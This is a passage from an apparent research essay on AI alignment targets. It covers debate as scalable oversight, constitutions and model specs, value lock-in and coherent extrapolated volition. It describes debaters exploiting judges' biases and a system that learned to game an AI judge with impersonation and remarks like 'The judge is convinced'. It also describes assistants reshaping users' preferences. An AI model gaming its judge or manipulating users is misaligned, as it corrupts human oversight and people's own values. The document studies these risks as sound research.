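When someone rates a chatbot's answer, they hear arguments only from the system that the rating rewards. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding an opponent for questions that a person can't judge well unaided. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. In this zero-sum game, a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards that system for winning.

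In one example, two systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which the judge prefers at first because it sounds warmer. The first system points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge changes her mind twice, each time because she has learned something relevant. After training, the system can skip the debate and give its opening answer.

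Debate trains AI systems to win the judge's verdict, which she gives after hearing the arguments. This resembles final evaluation, which rewarded a system for turning Bob into a believer before asking his opinion. A debater can likewise win by changing what the judge cares about, unless its opponent prevents it.

### What the proposal assumes about the judge

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can establish this for a given setting, but they support it with an argument from complexity theory. Suppose a system states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, far too many for the judge to count. The system must also give the count for each half of the range, and its opponent can say which half is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half until they disagree about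 a single number, which the judge can check. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems that would take her far too long to solve.

This argument treats the judge as a fixed, error-free rule that takes in the question and the statements and returns a verdict. She can change her mind during the debate, but the rule stays the same, and the theory does not record what she wanted beforehand. It does not distinguish between a judge who chooses Alaska because of her passport and one who chooses it because a debater has made her care less about warmth.

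The paper's experiment also used a fixed judge, an image classifier that received only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two programs argued for different digits and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

Irving and colleagues discuss one error that human judges make, belief bias, which is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes rather than by its logic. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the opponent may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, improving the instructions and conditions, training the judges, and identifying questions that people judge badly. They also expect skilled debaters to try to reduce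 or amplify the bias, which would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Researchers can compare the verdict with the truth when a debate is about facts, but when it is about values, the verdict may be the only standard. Suppose Alice judges a debate between two AI systems about whether she should give up her diet. One argues that the diet makes her anxious and spoils her evenings with friends. The other argues that it will probably give her more healthy years. Both are right, and Alice decides to give up the diet. Neither system lied, so refuting lies can't help. Alice may have come to understand her own values better, or a skilled debater may have talked her out of them.

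*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines the right answer as the one a person would give after learning of their own biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. The verdict in a debate is meant to approximate this answer. But Irving and Askell are unsure whether the idea is well defined for real people, and they expect some moral disagreements to survive reflection. In those cases, they say, an AI should choose an action that is acceptable either way, or do nothing while people deliberate further. The original debate proposal also lets a debater win by successfully arguing that the question has no clear answer, for example because Alaska and Bali are too different to compare.

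Debate is hard to test because Irving and Askell want to use it where there is no other source of truth to check the results against. They propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know, and finding out whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. Even if it carries over from physics to law, it may not carry over to values, since a judge who is good at spotting false claims may still be easy to talk out of caring about her health.

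Researchers can partly test debate on some value questions. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical CVs with white-sounding and African American-sounding names. Nobody knows which applicants an employer should call back, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so researchers could check whether a debate reduces the name's effect. This test works only where people already agree on such a constraint.

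Not knowing the right answers also limits attempts to make debate tolerate human error. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes letting one debater overturn a small fraction of the human judgments that the other's argument relies on. An argument then wins only if it would survive that many mistakes. The researcher Wei Dai asked how to set the fraction for questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time could sometimes supply better answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers could raise the fraction until debate stops being useful, then lower it a little. The second method would produce a workable fraction, but not one based on how often people are wrong.

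### When the opposing pushes cancel

The main defence of debate is that each system has an incentive to undo the other's influence. A simple model shows what this can achieve. Let $b$ be the judge's initial lean towards answer A, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be how far each side's case pushes her. Using the same curve as a reward model,

$$P(\text{judge picks A}) = \sigma(b + p_A - p_B).$$

Suppose the judge would pick A 73% of the time without hearing any arguments ($b = 1$). A lone adviser who argues for A with a push of 3 raises this to 98%. An equally persuasive opponent brings it back to 73%. The opponent has cancelled the adviser's influence, but if A is false, the judge is still wrong 73% of the time. For her to pick the true answer more often than not, the push towards it must exceed the push towards the falsehood by more than her initial lean, $b$.

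Equally skilled debaters may still push the judge unequally, because one answer may be easier to argue for. Suppose the judge starts out undecided and the pushes are 2.5 for A and 2 for B, so that she picks A 62% of the time. If both debaters become four times as persuasive, the pushes become 10 and 8, and she picks A 88% of the time.

On factual questions, this can be an advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which reports this effect, debaters argued about a story that they could read and the judge couldn't, and the text presumably offered more support for the true answer. On Alice's diet, one side may be more persuasive because it has a better reason, or because burgers are easier to make appealing than blood pressure readings. More skilful debaters would magnify the difference in either case. Irving and Askell likewise describe debate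 as an amplifier that may improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen those of judges below it.

An imbalance can also leave one side with no advocate, since the original game lets both debaters give the same answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told AI models about a judge who was likely to disagree with them on a moral question or matter of opinion, then asked which side they preferred to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's presumed view. If both debaters do this, the judge hears arguments only for the view she already holds. In theory, one debater could win by switching to a better answer, but only if the judge is open to persuasion.

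Speaking order is easier to deal with. If the last speaker benefits because nobody can reply, the two systems can speak at the same time, or debate twice and switch the order the second time.

The strict win-or-lose rule also removes one incentive to change the judge's preferences. A chatbot trained on Alice's satisfaction gains by making her easier to please, but a debater doesn't, because its opponent would find her just as easy to please. The incentive returns if both sides can gain from the same change, for instance if the developer also rewards both systems according to how much judges enjoy the debate. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but feared that the two would agree on consistent lies. They also warned that a system could hack the software so that both debaters always win.

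Even under the strict rule, neither debater has a reason to correct an influence on the judge that doesn't affect who wins. For example, if both debaters compare holidays mainly by price, the judge may care more about money afterwards.

### Evidence from human and AI judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway people who hear both sides. Each of 369 participants read one debate about a detective story, in which one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, using anchoring (heavy reliance on early information), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. They altered the true side in some debates and the false side in others. On average, verdicts moved towards the altered side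 by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

The average probably overstates the effect of such rhetoric in general, because the researchers first tested the rewritten debates on six AI judges and kept only those where the changes moved at least one judge towards the altered side and none away from it.

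The design also provides little evidence about whether an opponent can undo the influence. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the rebuttals answered the original case and couldn't point out the new fallacies or padding. The result shows that rhetoric can still sway people who hear both sides if nobody exposes it. Exposing it might help, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants identified the altered side after giving their verdict, and those who already disbelieved a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

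Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Some of this gap may reflect the difficulty of the mysteries rather than the speaking order, because the true side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two. In the debates on moral questions and matters of opinion, the AI judge favoured the second speaker.

A study from the same month found that debate improved people's judgments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Among the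 92 people in this part of the study, the share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. If those 23 people had only been guessing again, nine or ten would probably have switched from right to wrong. Among the 45 people who began with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, though this change was not statistically significant on its own. Debate seems to have reduced the influence of their earlier beliefs, but most of them still chose the wrong answer.

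In a comparison group, 80 people talked to a single AI adviser, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Thirty-four of the 80 changed their answer, compared with 23 of the 92 who read a debate. This fits the idea that the influence of opposing arguments partly cancels out and leaves an advantage for the truth. The comparison isn't exact, because people could question the adviser but only read the debate.

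The two studies are compatible, because each debater in the second could respond to what the other had said in earlier rounds, while the unaltered side in the detective debates could not. Neither study trained its debaters to win, so neither shows what a system would learn after many thousands of debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on such training with an AI judge. A system that argued alone learned to use impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". When the judge was deliberately weakened, letting the first speaker answer its opponent raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge without that extra turn. But the judge still became less reliable during training, at about the same rate.

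Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect models trained to imitate human judges to decide most debates. In Carro and colleagues' tests of AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues left value questions out of their 2026 study because a changed opinion would not show that anyone's judgment had improved. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, a check that doesn't require a known answer. If her opinion still shifts back and forth during the last statements, the debate isn't working. But a stable verdict doesn't show that the debate worked, since Alice might settle on burgers after one debate and on salads after another.

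Researchers could give the same value question to many similar people, varying the debaters and the speaking order. They could also ask again two weeks later, as Teng and colleagues did after their chatbot conversations. If the verdicts depended on who spoke first, they could hardly count as what people think on reflection. If the verdicts agreed, that would be better evidence, though the same answer might win every time because it is easier to make appealing.

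## Written principles and constitutions

In the methods described so far, a person's choices, ratings or verdicts determine what an AI system aims for, so the system may gain by changing that person. Developers can instead write down how a system should behave and train it to follow the text. That text stays the same even if Alice's assistant soothes her into wanting something different.

### Constitutional AI

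Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They trained an assistant to avoid harm using a list of about ten principles in plain English, which they called a constitution, instead of human labels showing which answers were harmful.

Training has two stages. In the first, researchers give a helpful chatbot a prompt meant to draw out bad behaviour. For example, they ask for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot agrees. They ask it to criticize its own reply, and it responds that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then ask for a rewrite, and the new reply advises against hacking. They can repeat the critique and rewrite several times, drawing a principle at random each time, before training a model on the final versions.

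The second stage works like RLHF, except that an AI model instead of a human rater judges the replies to harmful prompts. The new model writes two replies to each prompt, and the judge picks the one that better fits a principle. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both qualities. In Anthropic's earlier work, raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the assistant had learned to give them. With written principles, researchers can correct a habit like this without collecting new human ratings.

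### What the text protects against

A chatbot trained this way can't raise its harmlessness score by flattering a human rater or making a user easier to please, because an AI judge decides that score. It might still learn to sway the judge, as one system did when trained to argue without an opponent. Bai and colleagues kept human ratings for helpfulness, so the helpfulness training could still reward flattery.

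The protection also depends on the wording of the principle. Suppose an AI judge compares soothing Alice on the first of her ten evenings with ordering her a salad, and can predict everything that follows. Three possible principles lead to different results:

- "Choose the reply that leaves the user most satisfied over the ten evenings." The judge picks soothing, by 27 to 10.
- "Choose the reply that best serves the goals the user started with." The judge picks salad, and would still pick it if Alice later found a good reason to eat differently.
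- "Choose the reply that is better for the user's health." The judge picks salad, whatever Alice wants at any time.

The first principle is real-time evaluation put into words, so it again depends on Alice's wants, which can change. The second is initial evaluation, which risks reward lock-in. Only the third has a target that neither Alice nor the assistant can change, but it can still reward the assistant for changing Alice. If a nightly pep talk would make carefree Alice love salad, the judge would favour the pep talk.

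### Rules about outcomes and rules about influence

Those three principles all concern outcomes. A developer can also write rules about how a system may influence people, whatever the result. The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI now use contain both kinds of rule.

Anthropic released its current constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it directly in training, to create synthetic data and to rank responses. The constitution's main writers, Askell and Carlsmith, generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, so they spend much of the document explaining their reasons. Anthropic believes these explanations make good values more likely to develop in training (*Claude's new constitution*).

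To prevent manipulation, Askell and Carlsmith mostly restrict how Claude influences people. It may change beliefs and actions with evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. They also want it to offer balanced perspectives, encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that it could make their opinions more alike.

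On dependence and engagement, Anthropic's principles for Claude focus more on the outcome. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and people should leave feeling better off. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Claude should give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

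OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours, which restricts even persuasion by good arguments. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later version that emphasizes intellectual freedom, including people's freedom to explore and debate ideas. In October 2025, according to the *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties". The section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even when a user sees the assistant as a companion. It has the highest level of authority, so users and app developers can't override it.

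The table applies some of these rules to Alice's soothing assistant.

| Source | Rule | What it restricts | Does soothing Alice break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and Carlsmith | Don't exploit psychological weaknesses | The method | Only if the soothing works by exploiting her anxiety |
| Askell and Carlsmith | People should leave feeling better off | The outcome | No, because she does feel better |
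| Askell and Carlsmith | Reliance should be the kind a person would endorse on reflection | The outcome | It depends on which Alice reflects |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Don't try to change anyone's mind | The attempt | Only if the assistant is trying to change her |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance | The outcome | Only if it could lead her to rely on the assistant emotionally |

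The two companies' rules on reliance treat changed preferences differently. Suppose that after a month of personal conversations, a man would rather confide in a chatbot than in his friends. OpenAI's rule applies regardless of what he now wants, but Anthropic's depends on what he would endorse, which the conversations may also have changed. Askell and Carlsmith's warning sign for manipulation has the same gap. They ask Claude to be suspicious of influence that it expects would upset the person if they learned of it. Health-minded Alice would be upset to learn about the soothing, but carefree Alice might be grateful.

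Developers can often check a rule about methods by reading a transcript, but to check a rule about outcomes they usually need to know what the person was like before the interaction. The month-long ChatGPT trial had this information, but Sharma and colleagues could seldom get it from transcripts.

A written rule does not protect users if the rest of training works against it. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Users' ratings had helped make the model more flattering, though the Model Spec had not changed.

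### How AI could change the text

Developers revise these texts often. OpenAI had updated the Model Spec at least six times by August 2026. AI can influence the revisions, though some possible routes are better documented than others.

Askell and Carlsmith credit several Claude models with feedback on drafts of Claude's constitution and, in many cases, with first-draft text. They don't identify the passages, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude's suggestions changed its substance. They also hope that future Claude models will recognize much of themselves in the document. Such recognition would be weak evidence that the text is good, because developers train the models on it. It is conjecture, but a model trained on one version might also object to good changes in the next only because they are unfamiliar. Consulting the model would then tend to preserve the text instead of improving it.

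Developers also consult the public. OpenAI reports that its September 2025 revision of the Model Spec included several improvements based on public input, which it gathered through a process called Collective Alignment. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Spec as a document that evolves with community feedback and new cases. In an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues took the principles themselves from public deliberation. Tomašev and colleagues report that the resulting model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks.

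Many contributors presumably use AI already. Whether this has changed their contributions is unknown, but there is some reason to expect it has. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomized experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a comment on how chatbots should behave could be influenced in the same way. A developer could measure this effect by asking a random half of contributors to write without AI.

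The meaning of the text can also change without any edits. In Bai and colleagues' method, the reward model learns from a language model's interpretation of the principles, so replacing that language model could change what training rewards. Askell and Carlsmith use ethical terms with whatever meaning they normally have in context. If AI changed how people use a word like "manipulation", it would change what the constitution requires. For example, people who get constant reassurance from chatbots might stop thinking of it as flattery. This remains conjecture, and the developers' documents contain no direct evidence of it.

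Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which should never conflict with the constitution. It may use some of them in training without publishing them widely. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports Shany's objection that it is unclear what sources the guidelines draw on or how they rank against one another. Outsiders can't compare versions of guidelines they have never seen, as they can with the constitution.

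### When society changes and the text doesn't

A text that nobody revises could keep people from adapting as society changes. Tomašev and colleagues studied this risk by adding changing social conditions to their model of people and AI assistants. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, usually for 10,000 steps. Each person's values are a point in a space of 60 dimensions, of which 40 apply to everyone and 20 to particular communities. Another point represents the values that work best under current conditions, and it drifts slowly or sometimes jumps. People do better the closer they are to this point. They move towards it as they learn from experience, while the assistant pulls them back towards its record of their past values.

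In the simulations, a stronger pull left people worse off and made them slower to recover after a jump. The equations show why. If conditions change at a constant speed $v$, a person ends up trailing behind them by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $w$ is how fast the person learns from conditions, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its record. At the default settings, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are equal, so the person trails twice as far behind as they would without an assistant. If the pull is five times as strong, they trail six times as far behind. Yet the distance between the person and the assistant's record is $v/\lambda$ however strong the pull is. The assistant seems to understand them just as well, so they keep using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

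After a single jump, people eventually catch up, so "lock-in" in this part of the model means a long delay. With the default rates of learning, the equations imply that someone without an assistant closes half the gap in about 14 steps. With an assistant, this takes about 25 steps at the default pull and about 80 at a pull five times as strong.

Adding a constitution can make the gap permanent. In this version, a fixed text pulls every assistant towards one point while the assistant also tracks its user. Suppose the best value on some question moves from 0 to 1 and the constitution stays at 0. If the text and the user affect the assistant equally, and the other settings keep their defaults, people who learn only from conditions and their assistant settle at 0.5 and stay there as long as the text stays at 0. Two communities whose best values are +1 and −1 would settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even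 if they had no contact.

The delay can also slow social change, because people's values influence their institutions. If institutions follow public opinion as fast as people learn from conditions, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, even without AI. With the default pull from assistants and no constitution, the speed falls from half to a third, and with the stronger pull, it falls to a seventh. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

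The conclusion that anchoring people to old values makes them worse off largely follows from how the model measures well-being, which is by how closely people match current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some social changes, such as the erosion of human rights, are harmful, and that an anchor might then protect people. They propose assistants that reduce the anchoring when a user falls behind. But an assistant would have to know where the user ought to be, and they admit that in practice it would need a proxy.

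They suggest that constitutions use sets of principles that vary with context. They also think that a constitution that favours judgment over strict rules, as Anthropic's does, should in principle cope better with change. But such a constitution leaves more for the model to decide when interpreting it.

### The lock-in hypothesis

AI might also entrench a population's views when no text prescribes them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this could happen through double counting. Suppose Alice tells a chatbot that fasting is healthy, and its developer trains the next version on many conversations like hers. The new version repeats the claim to her, and she takes this as independent confirmation. She becomes more confident, and her conversations are then used to train the version after that.

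In their formal model, one AI and $N-1$ people estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person collects noisy evidence and hears the AI's estimate, which in turn draws on everyone's beliefs. Let $t_A$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and $t_H$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If

$$(N-1)\,t_A\,t_H > 1,$$

the group has no chance of converging on the truth, however much evidence it collects. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues note that larger groups won't automatically meet the condition, since people tend to give each voice less weight in a bigger crowd.

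They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information was those people's opinions. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one extreme. However, the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the result doesn't show how much real people would defer to a chatbot.

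Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations from a site that offered users access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, and found that the trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could study. Over the year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, the results on all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two were statistically significant.

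Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The measure also records which subjects people raise, and an update could change that without changing anyone's opinion. The theorem is about questions with a correct answer. People who come to share a preference may not be wrong about anything, although the same loop could still reduce the variety of what they want.

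A fixed text would break the loop on the matters it covers. If the AI takes its position from the text and ignores users' opinions, $t_A$ is zero and the condition can't hold. But in Tomašev and colleagues' model, the constitution kept people from catching up with a changed society in the same way. Revising the text after public consultation would let it follow society, but double counting would return, more slowly, whenever contributors repeated views they had picked up from AI. To prevent that, developers would need to know which opinions people had formed without AI, which will become harder to find out as more people use it.

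## Idealized preferences

If AI has already influenced people's opinions, a developer could instead aim for preferences people haven't formed yet, the ones they would have if they knew more and had longer to think. Philosophers call these idealized preferences. A simple example is what Alice would drink if she had read the smoothie's label.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the best-known proposal of this kind for AI, describes a goal for a superintelligent system. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Taking A is Fred's decision, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to have B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

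Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to humanity and corrects for much more than missing facts. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition with Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he has a meta-preference to become less hateful. If he did, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

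Yudkowsky uses three provisional terms to describe how far to trust an extrapolation of what someone would want. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if given one but would complain if they didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. At a short distance, Fred, who wants a diamond, would accept box B as soon as he heard the diamond was in it. At a medium distance, he would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should go only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too eager to interfere for someone's own good.

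Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow, Yudkowsky sees no good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. Later in the essay, he doubts whether such rules should be built in from the start, because they might make a faulty first version hard to replace. He intends CEV only as a first version, which would find out what people would want to replace it with.

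### Full-information accounts

Philosophers had already used idealized preferences to explain what makes something good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would not benefit her. Because of cases like this, most philosophers who base a person's good on her desires look to the desires she would have if she were informed. Sobel traces these full-information accounts to John Stuart Mill and names Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among their defenders.

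Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly confronted the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Railton imagined a fully informed version of the person and asked what that version would want the actual person to want. The answers can differ. An Alice who knew everything about nutrition would have no use for a cookery course, but she might well want the actual Alice to take one. Railton's version suits an assistant better because the assistant has to help the actual Alice.

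### What an ideal target protects against

What Alice would want under better conditions is a counterfactual judgment, so changing the actual Alice need not change it. Carroll and colleagues class CEV as an example of privileged reward, which scores every step by one chosen reward function:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the ideal state of mind, which the person may never reach. If a fully informed Alice would still prefer salad, the assistant gains nothing by soothing her and ordering burgers, even if she ends up content. Under initial evaluation, the assistant would also order salad, but it would keep serving the smoothie that she wrongly thought was healthy on the first day. Evaluating by her idealized preferences avoids this mistake.

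Nobody can observe $\theta^*$ directly, however. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to find it. A developer could correct people's answers for every bias and inconsistency, but nobody has the accurate model of human error this would require. Or the developer could put people into the ideal state and ask them, but the philosopher Roderick Firth thought an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. In practice, an AI would have to estimate $\theta^*$ from actual people, and its influence on those people can affect the estimate.

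### The starting person

Suppose the developer extrapolates from Alice as she is on the tenth evening, after the assistant has soothed her. Giving her the facts does not undo the soothing, because it changed how much she cares about her health, not her beliefs. An informed but carefree Alice scores ten burger evenings at 30. If the assistant had left her alone, the extrapolation would have started from health-minded Alice, who scores ten salad evenings at 10. The late starting date therefore turns the privileged reward into final evaluation, and the assistant gains by soothing her.

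Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, starts from "currently existing humans", many of whom have had years of exposure to chatbots and feed algorithms. A developer who started from the people of 2010 would avoid most of that exposure but would also leave out whatever people have learned since, including any moral progress.

Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include moral progress that the people it starts from would not yet recognize as progress. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. This makes him unsure about a safeguard he calls the Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. A judge from 1800 might have stopped the abolition of slavery after seeing what it led to.

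If extrapolation worked as well as Yudkowsky hopes, it would hardly matter which date's preferences were extrapolated, because people from 1800, 2010 and today would all reach the same conclusions. The date matters if those conclusions depend on people's initial preferences or on how those preferences are extrapolated.

### The order of arguments

To see how the route can matter, suppose Alice is undecided about her diet and has not heard two arguments. The long-view argument is that moods pass and the older Alice counts as much as the present one, so she should distrust the pull of the moment. The present-day argument is that nobody knows who they will be in thirty years, so she should distrust appeals to distant benefits.

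Let $x$ be her lean towards healthy eating, starting at 0. The long-view argument adds 2 and the present-day argument subtracts 2. But once she accepts either argument, she distrusts the considerations behind the other, so hearing it no longer changes $x$.

| Heard first | Start | After one argument | After both | After hearing both again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long view | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Present day | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

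Either way, Alice ends up knowing the same facts and having heard the same arguments, and going over them again doesn't change her mind. An AI that ran her reflection could decide whether she settled on salad or burgers without telling her anything false. This is also true if the AI only simulates her reflection. It would not affect the actual Alice, but it would have chosen the preference it is supposed to satisfy.

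If an ideal thinker would weigh both arguments at once, the developer has to decide how much weight each deserves, and Alice's psychology doesn't determine that. Averaging over the two orders gives 0, the indecision she started with. Yudkowsky would say the result has a large spread and would have the AI leave her options open.

Ten arguments can be presented in 3,628,800 different orders. Yudkowsky worries about programmers having a similar freedom to keep redefining the extrapolation until they like the result. He would allow them about three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and strongly advises against sixteen. By the same measure, someone who chooses the order of ten arguments could have up to about 22 bits of influence, if every order led to a different conclusion. Debate is also a form of reflection, so whoever sets its speaking order has some of this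 influence.

### Answers that confirm themselves

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) takes into account how people would mature together, and an AI that carries out their volition will be part of the world they mature in. The AI's output therefore affects the future it is extrapolating. Yudkowsky recognized that this could lead to an infinite recursion but had not solved the problem when he wrote the proposal.

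Suppose the question is whether assistants should soothe people like Alice. If they do, people become carefree and approve of being soothed, but if they don't, people stay health-minded and disapprove. Either answer comes true once the AI acts on it, so an AI could pick the one that is easier to satisfy and still report the resulting volition accurately. The muddled banana-eater presents the opposite problem, since whichever answer the AI acts on turns out wrong.

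Yudkowsky also thinks different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He would accept this as long as the result was a good world to live in. But judging which results are good enough also requires a standard, which the programmers' choice of definition would partly determine. As one limit on influence, he proposes that a working CEV should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, so that they keep developing their own philosophies. This would prevent persuasion, but living in a world the AI had rearranged would still change people.

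### Whether one adviser can judge every life

Sobel himself had criticized full-information accounts in 1994, and Connie Rosati did so in 1995. They objected that, to compare two lives, a fully informed adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. For example, appreciating a monk's life may take a faith and patience that a gambler lacks, while appreciating the gambler's may take a love of risk, and nobody can have both characters at once.

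Living the two lives one after the other would not show the adviser what each is like on its own, because a monk who remembers the casino is not living the life of a monk who has never been inside one. Wiping the adviser's memory between lives and restoring everything at the end only postpones the problem. The adviser's character would still affect how the memories are weighed, and a patient adviser may weigh them differently from a restless one. L. A. Paul later made a related argument about experiences that nobody can know in advance.

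The objection is weaker for small choices. To advise Alice on dinner, someone needs to know what salads, burgers and heart disease are like, and one person can know all three. The objection is strongest for choices that shape a whole life, which CEV would have to handle. A developer could instead use several advisers, each with experience of a different life, but would need a rule for resolving their disagreements.

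### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch asked in 2005 what justifies correcting people's desires if those desires are what make things good for them. As Sobel reports the argument, Enoch compares this correction to changing a watch's battery, which makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and nobody would have a reason to change the battery. Enoch concludes that if informed desires are better than uninformed ones, they must better track something that is good independently of what anyone desires.

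Sobel replies that information has a simpler purpose, to give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has them clean their palate between flavours, keeps them equally hungry and varies the order of tasting. The tester can do this without knowing or caring which flavour the person will prefer. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the answer would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to predict.

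Sobel's reply is a good defence of correcting mistakes about the options. But varying the order works for ice cream because the person's taste stays the same and the order only adds noise. Varying the order of Alice's two arguments would reveal two settled views, and more trials would not show which is correct. Sobel's reply also doesn't explain why an AI should extrapolate Fred without his hatred, since Fred may know exactly what killing Steve would be like. Yudkowsky relies on Fred's wish to be a better person to justify removing the hatred. An assistant that talked Fred out of that wish would change the result of the extrapolation, even if he hated Steve no more than before.

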